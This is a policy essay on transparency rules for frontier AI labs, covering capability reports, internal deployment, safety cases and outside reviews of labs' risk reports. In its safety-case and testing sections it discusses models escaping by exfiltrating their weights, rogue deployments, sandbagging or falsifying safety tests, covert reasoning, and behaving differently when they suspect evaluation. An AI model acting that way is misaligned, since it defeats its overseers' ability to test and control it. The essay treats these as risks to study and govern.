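Even if China already knows everything, other American companies may not. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's essay raised this problem, pointing out that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The same goes for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Internal test scores, outside access and freedom for employees to talk would show all of them which research directions work and help them raise very large investments. Outside access would also let them train their own models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation.

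Another participant answered that these were good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but that a rule for every company should be judged by whether companies would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind, and whether that would outweigh the benefit of informing everyone else. The original commenter was sympathetic, but still worried that information might flow from careful companies to reckless ones. He also saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce spending on safety.

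Kokotajlo's essay deals mainly with foreign adversaries and barely addresses this objection. He comes closest to answering it on the podcast, where he says that companies won't use their lead to improve safety anyway. If he is right, losing a lead does little to reduce safety. But it could still leave less time, because the whole field might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and his reply doesn't address that.

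The *AI 2040 transparency plan* responds to the objection by arguing that if every company could immediately see every other company's algorithms, finding a better one would no longer give anyone an advantage, so there would be less reason to race for it. Its example is a line of research that might make models more capable but would stop them reasoning in readable text. Each company now has a reason to pursue it in case a rival does. Under full openness, each could see that nobody else was making a serious attempt, and would gain no lasting advantage by starting.

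This is a stronger answer, but according to the plan, more moderate transparency would remove much less of the incentive. The 2025 proposals would therefore reveal enough to encourage rivals while leaving the leader's methods worth racing for. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement of how much the proposals would speed rivals up.

Theory gives some support to the hope that openness could slow a race. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes "Racing to Ruin", in which researchers at MIT and Columbia model two firms competing under the threat of disaster. A stable slowdown is possible in the model, but it requires some transparency about what the firms are developing and confidence by each firm that the other is trustworthy and rational. Disclosure provides only the transparency, though firms that can see each other keeping a promise may come to trust each other more.

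### Which premises need short timelines

Many people who doubt that AGI is close could still accept much of this argument.

| Premise | Does it need short timelines? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI may arrive this decade | Yes | It is a claim about the date |
| The company keeps it secret for months | No, but fast progress makes it matter more | A lab can withhold a model in any decade |
| A small group checks and decides | No | Secrecy keeps the group small whenever AGI comes |
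| The group misses a hidden failure | Partly | More years would give alignment research a chance to improve |
| The group gains unprecedented power | No | It depends on what the system can do |
| Disclosure is worth its cost | Partly | Rivals have more room to speed up if they are not yet racing flat out |

The case for disclosure would be weaker in one respect if AGI arrived later. If the race had not yet reached full speed, news of a breakthrough could accelerate it more, and the old argument for secrecy would be somewhat stronger.

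Short timelines mainly make disclosure more urgent. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports fears that companies will not have time to prepare suitable safeguards, in which case disclosure may be the only way for outsiders to find out whether companies are responding adequately. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* notes that people disagree about whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks, and argues that published safety practices and test results would give policymakers evidence about whether to regulate further. That argument applies whether a government expects AGI in 2028 or 2045, although the later date would give it less reason to hurry.

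## Reporting new capabilities before a model is released

A capability report would let people outside a frontier lab know what its models can do, whether or not the lab sells access to them. Its usefulness would depend on what triggers a report, what the report contains, who receives it and how soon.

Kokotajlo has proposed two versions of this requirement. In the one he wrote with Ball for TIME in 2024, a lab would only have to give notice that it had reached a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. The federal AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) could make the announcement without naming the lab. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with both men, Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which sorts its models into numbered AI Safety Levels.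 Anthropic would have to report a model's move from level 2 to level 3 once the company was "really convinced of it". A lab without a safety plan would have to publish one.

In the version from Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, a lab would promise that once it reached a certain score on certain benchmarks, it would post a public leaderboard with its best internal results on every capability of interest. The table compares both versions with Anthropic's proposed rule, which is tied to a model's release.

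| | 2024 version | 2025 version | Rule tied to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The lab first observes a major new capability, by its own safety plan | The lab reaches set scores on named benchmarks | The lab releases a new model or adds a substantial capability to an old one |
| Content | The fact, without the method | Best internal scores | Tests, results and safeguards |
| Recipient | The public, perhaps through a government institute | The public | The public |
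| Deadline | None in days | None in days | The release itself |

The missing deadlines matter because without one, a lab could delay reporting a new capability. In IFP's August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a federal bill that would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Capability reports could have a similar limit, but someone would have to decide when the period starts. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had preliminary evidence on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, as defined in its safety framework. It moved work on the model into more secure research environments. Under Ball's standard, a lab in that position could wait to report until it was convinced the model had those abilities. It would be better to start the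 period when a lab changes its precautions because of the evidence, since that decision has a date.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a lab called Tern has a safety plan with a threshold for AI research, which a model crosses by doing a week of a junior researcher's work without help. Tern has also promised to publish a model's scores on a research benchmark once the model reaches 70%. In March, a new model crosses the threshold and scores 74%, and staff begin to use it. After more training, it scores 85% in June, and Tern releases it in September.

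| Month | Public learns under a rule tied to release | Public learns under the 2024 version | Public learns under the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Nothing | Some lab, perhaps unnamed, has a model that can do a week of junior research work | Tern's best score is 74%, alongside its best scores in hacking, biology and so on |
| June | Nothing | Nothing new, because the model has crossed no further threshold | Tern's best score is now 85% |
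| September | Test results and safeguards | Nothing new, apart from the release | Little new, because the scores are already up |

Both of Kokotajlo's versions give six months' warning. If AI had already raised Tern's research multiplier to 3, Tern would make a year's worth of ordinary progress in that time. If Tern decided in August to keep the model for itself, the rule tied to release would never require a report.

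The 2024 notice explains what the model can do but not how fast it is improving. The leaderboard shows the improvement, but few readers would know what 74% means. If the model had scored 68% in March, the leaderboard would also have stayed empty, even though the model had reached a threshold that Tern itself considered important. If Tern's plan had set that threshold at a month of work instead of a week, there might have been no notice before September. A law could avoid these problems by requiring a report as soon as either trigger was met, with the threshold explained in words and the scores attached.

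### Whether "deploy" includes internal use

Most of the danger the authors worry about comes before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company's own staff could misuse a powerful model, that the model could act against the company while staff are using it, and that thieves could steal its weights even if nobody was using it. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms, but it also wants tests earlier in development and forecasts of a model's abilities before training starts.

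Many laws put their duties on whoever "deploys" an AI system, so whether those duties apply depends on what the word means. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain escapes its agreement with Britain by reading "deploy" narrowly. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

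Three bills in the US Senate and one in Vermont use similar wording to explicitly define a deployer as someone who uses or operates an AI system for internal use. Two Colorado laws define "deploy" as "use", without saying where or by whom. The EU's AI Act uses "placing on the market" for sale and "putting into service" for other uses, including a provider's own. A Texas bill defined "deploy" as to "put into effect or commercialize", and Stix and colleagues infer from the "or" that a system can be deployed without being sold.

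They said they weren't recommending creative readings of these laws, only showing what the words could support. That caution is justified, because the explicit definitions come from bills, and a definition is useful only if the duty attached to it is. In one of their examples, a lab uses an AI system to assign tasks to its research engineers, and a Washington State bill might then forbid the system to discriminate among them, which has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. The European reading also has a gap, because the definition of "putting into service" that they quote mentions AI systems, while the one for "placing on the market" mentions both systems and general-purpose models. The review is most useful to people drafting new laws, who can borrow wording that plainly covers internal use.

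In other industries, some US rules apply before a product is sold. A laboratory must register with the government before it possesses certain dangerous pathogens, and a pesticide maker needs a permit before testing a new product. The rule for chemical research is closer to a capability report because it requires information instead of permission. A company that makes small amounts of a new substance for research must assess the health risks and notify everyone who may come into contact with it, including employees. An AI law could also require disclosure before release, though the whole public may be exposed to a dangerous model.

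### Regulating the company instead of the model

Even a law that clearly covered internal use would have to say which models it covered. SB 1047 set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such thresholds soon become a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Models like it improve when they get more computing power to think about a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing power.

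It is also hard to say what counts as training. If a lab uses one model to generate data for another, does the computing power for both count? If an AI system covered by the law discovers a much more efficient design, does the duty also apply to a small model built on that design? Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature could answer such questions, but that different states would answer them differently and companies would exploit the differences.

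A law could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability. This seems more direct, but it would give labs a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would make the law apply to them. The 2024 version of the capability report has a milder form of this problem, because a lab that doesn't run a test has no result to report.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies rather than individual models, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model was a new one. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was training, storing or using, and what tests it had run. Between these reports, it might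 also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

For capability reports, this improves on both of Kokotajlo's versions. When only a discovery triggers a report, silence may mean that a lab found nothing or that it didn't look. A lab that must report every quarter has to say that it found nothing and list its tests, and it is easier to punish a lab for a false statement than for a missing one. Quarterly reports would still be slow when research is moving fast. At a research multiplier of 10, three months would contain about sixteen months of ordinary progress, so much of the timely information would have to come from the extra reports on major decisions.

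Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts have long experience with this tactic, and that it would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They worry more that dangerous abilities might spread to cheaper models from companies the law doesn't cover. They have no good answer to that, except that the companies at the frontier would still need rules of their own.

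### Thresholds and tests

A lab that writes its own thresholds can set them high or leave them vague, and two labs with equally capable models might report at different times. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, supported the 2024 proposals but doubted that companies would consistently follow them in good faith, so he also wanted compulsory third-party tests. The 2025 version has the same problem if the company chooses the benchmarks and the scores. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write common guidelines, including thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems that do AI research. Until such thresholds exist, publishing the plans at least lets outsiders notice when a lab raises a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it.

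Even a precisely worded threshold can be hard to apply. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) define the point at which AI agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering. A lab reaches it when doing without the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. No lab will run that experiment, so managers would have to guess whether they had reached the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action.

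Capabilities may also grow without an obvious jump. Before June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. A lab could justify several dates during such a rise as the point when it crossed a threshold, so a series of figures is more informative than a single announcement.

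Once models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, their scores may stay flat even as the models get much better. One alternative is to measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a human would need. This measure has no upper limit, but someone has to keep writing and timing longer tasks. Fist and colleagues report that the length of software engineering tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months.

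A test result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model may do much better with more time to think, better tools or several attempts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several labs' reports on chemical and biological tests against a common reporting standard, and found that describing these conditions in detail was among the weaker points of every report. Tern could have lowered its score from 74% to 68%, and avoided having to post anything, by giving the model less time. A reporting rule should therefore require labs to test a model with at least the tools and computing power that their own staff use, and to publish the conditions with the score.

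More thorough testing won't help if the model does badly on purpose. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents with goals of their own might falsify safety experiments to conceal those goals. A lab can partly protect itself by comparing test results with the model's performance in daily work. If a model fails research tests but staff rely on it for research, the tests have understated its ability. This comparison doesn't work for abilities that staff have no reason to use, such as designing a weapon.

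### Whether a report helps attackers

If a company announces that its model can find serious flaws in common software, criminals learn that this is possible, and thieves learn which company to steal from. Kokotajlo's argument that China will find out anyway is much weaker for criminals and terrorists, because they have no spies in the labs.

The anonymity in the 2024 version helps here because it hides the target and doesn't reveal the method. But it probably wouldn't last, since so few labs are at the frontier. While it did last, nobody would know which lab to ask about what it is doing to address the danger. A short delay before telling the public would often be better. The lab could give a government agency the details at once and the public a general notice some weeks later, when defenders have had time to prepare. The law would have to fix the length of the delay, or it could become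 permanent.

### Who should receive the reports

Clymer and colleagues recommend that labs rapidly tell their home governments when AI-accelerated research produces a potentially catastrophic risk, even if only an internal model is involved. Governments could also test internal models continuously and interview technical staff. The recommendation came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, and some of the authors work at Chinese institutions.

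An agency can receive details that would be dangerous to publish, and it may have the power to act on them. It also needs people who understand them. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies. But an agency answers to the president, and Kokotajlo worries that if AGI is kept secret, the White House and the company will be on the same side. Reporting only to the executive branch would not address that worry.

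Congress is the alternative. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the AI Futures Project's blog, makes a Joint Select Committee on AGI its main institutional proposal. The committee would bring together the best-informed members of both houses for perhaps two years, with specialist staff. It could hold hearings, handle confidential information and subpoena the heads of labs. The post does not give the organisation's official view, though it says that most of the staff tentatively agree with it.

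Marsh prefers Congress because its members have different values and skills, and because a new president can replace an administration's priorities overnight. The existing committees that might do the job are very large and overburdened, and have no AI subcommittee. He acknowledges that few members know much about AGI and that Congress moves very slowly.

A committee of this kind would be good at questioning companies, but it would have trouble knowing when to do so, because a subpoena is most useful to someone who already suspects that a document exists. Capability reports would give the committee reason to suspect something, so it would work better reviewing those reports alongside an agency than replacing one. The committee would last only two years and could miss the most important reports if they arrive in the third, so Congress should at least make it renewable.

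The public has no subpoena power, but it is the only recipient that a company and a president can't persuade to keep quiet. The best arrangement is probably a short public notice for every report, with the sensitive details going to the agency and the committee together.

### Reporting how much of the research AI does

The AI 2027 authors care at least as much about whether AI systems are speeding up a lab's research as about how a model scores on tests. A lab could report on that speedup separately. Fist and colleagues list five categories of information that would help. Their list builds partly on *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report that also names Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team.

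- General capabilities and the science of AI: performance of internal models on long and messy tasks, progress in learning continually and from fewer examples, how well simulated environments build skills, how capability grows with resources, what each part of training contributes, and how best to divide computing power.
- Ability to do AI research: tests of software and hardware engineering, of proposing and running experiments, and of setting a team's direction and priorities.
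- The company's own automation: changes in the number of human research staff and in AI use, the computing power spent on experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, the tasks that staff delegate and how often a human reviews them, the difference between internal and public models, the speed and causes of progress, the data used for training, the division of computing power among uses, and researchers' own impressions.
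- Risk management: the company's framework, what it does to carry it out, and any incidents.
- Model specifications.

The third category bears most directly on the argument about secrecy, because it includes the internal-public gap. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures and advise reading them together. For example, if a lab lets AI make more of its high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-written work, that is more alarming than either change alone. They also want to know whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which a combined total would hide.

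People disagree about who should see such figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They suggest this for AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert controls, the division of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require confidential disclosure to the federal government, so that official reviews don't miss advances that result from automation. The Institute for Progress generally prefers publication. It argues that leading labs in the United States and China probably know most of the industry-wide technical facts already, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial secrecy. It makes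 an exception for some breakthroughs that foreign rivals don't know about.

OpenAI has shown that a lab can publish figures of this sort. By mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The company warned that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that research as a whole probably isn't accelerating as fast as they are. The figures are much better than nothing, but they aren't an estimate of the research multiplier.

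OpenAI also said that the law should require it and other companies to track this progress in public. Oddly, Fist and colleagues ask for less. They want Congress to require disclosure about risk management, incidents and model specifications, but would leave the rest to persuasion by employees and industry bodies. They give little reason for this beyond saying that legal mandates should focus on risk. Yet voluntary disclosure may fail one of their own tests for a good policy, which is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A company that publishes gives its rivals useful information and gets none back from those that don't publish.

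## Publishing the case that a model is safe

Kokotajlo wants labs to publish their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system will not cause a catastrophe. Capability reports would show outsiders what a model can do, but not why the lab thinks it is safe to use.

Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every British offshore platform write a safety case and submit it to a regulator. Until then, operators had mainly followed detailed rules, which a company could obey without asking how its own platform might catch fire. Britain's nuclear plants and military equipment have safety cases too.

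A system can have a safety case and still be unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and that they had missed serious dangers. An AI company that has already decided to use a model may be just as tempted to assume the model is safe.

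### A small safety case, step by step

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. There are three basic reasons to believe that a model won't cause a particular harm: it can't, it won't try, or something would stop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence the same way, into means, motive and opportunity. The simplest safety cases are arguments that the model lacks the means.

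Suppose that Tern, the invented lab from the previous section, wants its staff to use a new model for three months before release. One danger is that the model might escape, by copying its weights to computers outside the company and running there. Tern's case could go like this:

1. Claim: the model will not cause a catastrophe by escaping in the next three months, while staff use it with their present tools.
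2. Argument: to escape, the model would have to get hold of its weights, send them out of Tern's network and find computers to run on. If it can't do one of these things, it can't escape.
3. Evidence: Tern built a copy of its network and had the model try to send the weights out 20 times. It failed every time.
4. Assumption about the tests: the model did its best, and the copy was no harder to get out of than the real network.
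5. Assumption about the future: staff will use the model that Tern tested, and Tern will repeat the tests before training it further or giving it new tools.

The claim may be true but too narrow. It doesn't cover a model that sabotages the company's research without escaping, or one that helps an employee build a weapon. The argument in step 2 could also miss a way for the model to escape, such as persuading an employee to carry the weights out of the building.

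After 20 failures in 20 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Tern would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%. Even 1% is high for a model that gets many chances, because the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 63%.

Step 4 fails if the model recognises that it is being tested and underperforms on purpose. Step 5 fails if an engineer gives the model a new tool without anyone considering its effect on the safety case.

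Arguments from inability also stop working once a model can do the tasks in the tests. The lab then has to show either that the model won't try or that safeguards would catch it. Companies already combine these arguments. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues mainly from the company's alignment tests, but also claims that the model was unable to undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

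### What the authors want published

Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal in TIME contains two standards. Ideally, a lab would explain how its models will pursue the intended goals and obey the intended principles. Failing that, it would justify its belief that they won't cause a catastrophe. A lab could meet the lower standard with a model whose goals it didn't understand, if the model was too weak or too well guarded to do much harm.

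The cases would cover internal models, with redactions for sensitive intellectual property. The public and scientists would evaluate the arguments and offer feedback, instead of a regulator approving them.

In a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo adds that a lab should keep the case up to date, publish supporting documents with it and welcome public comment. The lab should also encourage employees to post their own views of the case, including critical ones, without prior vetting. That could be the most useful addition, because employees know what the case leaves out.

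### Ten to a thousand times more brainpower

Kokotajlo argues that his measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, with more people analysing the safety cases, studying the models for signs of misalignment and using the latest models for alignment research. Publishing the safety cases helps mainly with analysing them. Studying and using the models depends on his separate proposal to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to internal models.

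He doesn't show how he got the range. He expects a few dozen people to do this work in a secret project. If there are 30 of them, working full time, then 10 times as much labour means 300 full-time people, and 1,000 times means 30,000. Ten thousand outsiders who each gave one hour a week would supply only about eight times as many hours as the 30 insiders. Reaching the bottom of the range would therefore take a few hundred people working full time or more than 10,000 giving an hour a week. Reaching the top would take a new profession or a great deal of help from AI.

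AI could plausibly help readers check the case that a model is safe, and Anthropic already includes a review by Claude in its risk assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude's review raised one of his own worries, that a company which knows what it will measure may end up managing the measurement. But readers who rely on a model to check the case for that same model are trusting the system under examination.

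What readers can do in the hours they have matters more than the number of hours. They need to see the evidence as well as the argument, and they need enough skill to judge it. The company also has to change something in response before the decision is final. Current practice meets these conditions only in part.

### What the labs publish now

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing the case that its models are safe. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside review by METR (2025). METR obtained additional non-public evidence, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions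 as a result.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires it to publish such a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The change brought the policy closer to what Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for, but weakened the commitment to pause.

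The February report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests, persuaded it.

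That is a good example of what a second reader can do. Any careful person with the survey results could have found the miscounted answer. The larger criticism, that AI might speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it, required expertise but no confidential information.

The next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models up to 15 July, including one that the public can't use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that this model, Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic, a leading lab, has met the authors' demand that safety cases cover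 internal models, which shows that the demand is practical.

The misalignment section is a full safety case with eight main claims. Anthropic divides the risk into three sources, and for each one multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs (*p*), the harm to expect if it does (*h*) and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent (*u*):

Risk = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃

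The claims then give rough, verbal values to the terms.

| Source of risk | Probability or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment the company knows about | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe misalignment across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

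Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure its terms. The terms also aren't independent, which is a more serious problem. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning something harmful without showing it in their written reasoning. The company acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

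In an example with invented numbers, dangerous misalignment has a 5% chance of existing and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards if it does, for a combined risk of 1%. If there is also a 10% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and those would raise the two figures to 50% and 80%, the combined risk becomes 4.9%. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the first claim, that the model lacks such capabilities, is wrong.

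Mowshowitz also objects to the list Anthropic uses to argue that its threat modelling is sufficient. The list gives eight ways in which misalignment might lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. He thinks that dealing with these eight is little evidence of safety from dangers Anthropic didn't think of. He also thinks the threat model leaves out harm that is incidental to what an AI agent is trying to do, which he says was much of the harm in OpenAI's recent incidents.

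Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post published the next day. The company's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy for its models.

METR reviewed both sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes METR as doubting the methodology but agreeing that the risk was low.

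METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date the assessment applied to. At a research multiplier of 3, which doubles the overall pace, the company would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

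The same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

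This is the biggest practical problem for Kokotajlo's claim about brainpower. Having many people examine the evidence helps most when it is ambiguous, and in this case almost none of them could see it. The 2024 proposal allows redactions for intellectual property without limiting them, so a lab could comply with it and still withhold most of what a critic would need. METR's practice is a partial remedy. The reviewer may say publicly whether the company redacted anything and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

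OpenAI and Google DeepMind have internal procedures that resemble parts of this. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal advisory group reviews them. The framework also applies to important AI agents that the company uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance. But the public mainly sees the results in the system cards of released models.

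DeepMind's framework provides for "safety case reviews" before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. In September 2025, DeepMind extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. It has published separate safety reports on major models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the framework doesn't commit it to publishing the safety cases. A company can therefore do much of the work of a safety case for an internal model without publishing anything for the public to comment on.

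### METR's look inside four companies

An outsider can write the assessment instead. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote a public report on all four.

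METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They could not have made it robust against serious efforts to find and stop it, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

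That finding rules out the simplest argument for a safety case, which is that a company's agents are unable to start a rogue deployment. None of the four companies could confidently say this. They could say only that their agents couldn't sustain a rogue deployment for long against a determined response.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have dropped out before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR, which depends on good relations with the companies, also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible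 nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, complained about a more basic limit in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026). She writes that evaluators have to justify in advance why each piece of information they want to publish is closely connected to misalignment risk. METR had to know the structure of its argument before it wrote its questions. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form that humans can't read, and all four companies said they did not use such designs, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd.

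A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. Once its members could talk to other researchers, new considerations came up immediately.

Her experience supports Kokotajlo's view that if more people looked, they would notice more. It also suggests that companies' usual practice of writing an argument and then releasing the facts that support it is a poor way to discover unforeseen dangers.

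### Whether the science can support a safety case

Engineers who write a safety case for an oil platform know how steel behaves in a fire, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how training shapes a model's goals, as Kokotajlo himself emphasises. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent at best. There is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that a company has trained its models to do well on those tests. Companies also don't make standard claims that an auditor could check.

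If that is right, a published case might do harm by making a guess look like engineering. Numbered claims and 186 pages can make a case look more rigorous than its evidence justifies, and the Nimrod's safety case reassured people for a similar reason.

Some safety arguments need little theory. Tern can count how often its model escapes from a copy of the company's network without knowing anything about the model's goals. But METR's findings suggest that this kind of argument is getting harder to make for the best models, and the remaining arguments rely much more on alignment or monitoring.

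Immature science is a reason to publish the evidence as well as the verdict. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. A weak case is also informative. If a company's best argument for using a model is that earlier models turned out fine, legislators and the public should know that. Publishing a weak case could falsely reassure people, but keeping it private wouldn't improve the argument, and the company would probably use the model anyway.

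### Models that suspect a test

Most evidence about whether a model would try to do harm comes from tests, and models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

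Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considers it. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to look for cases in which awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to the LessWrong user cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the same post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

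Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and it passes a test that an aligned model always passes. A misaligned model also always passes if it suspects it is being tested, but otherwise passes only 20% of the time.

| How often a misaligned model suspects the test and behaves well | Chance that it is misaligned, after it passes |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.2% |
| 43% of the time | 5.7% |
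| 96% of the time | 9.7% |

The test removes most of the worry in the first row and almost none in the last. The last row is a worst case because it assumes the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, which AISI's figure doesn't show. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much if the model recognises them all by the same signs.

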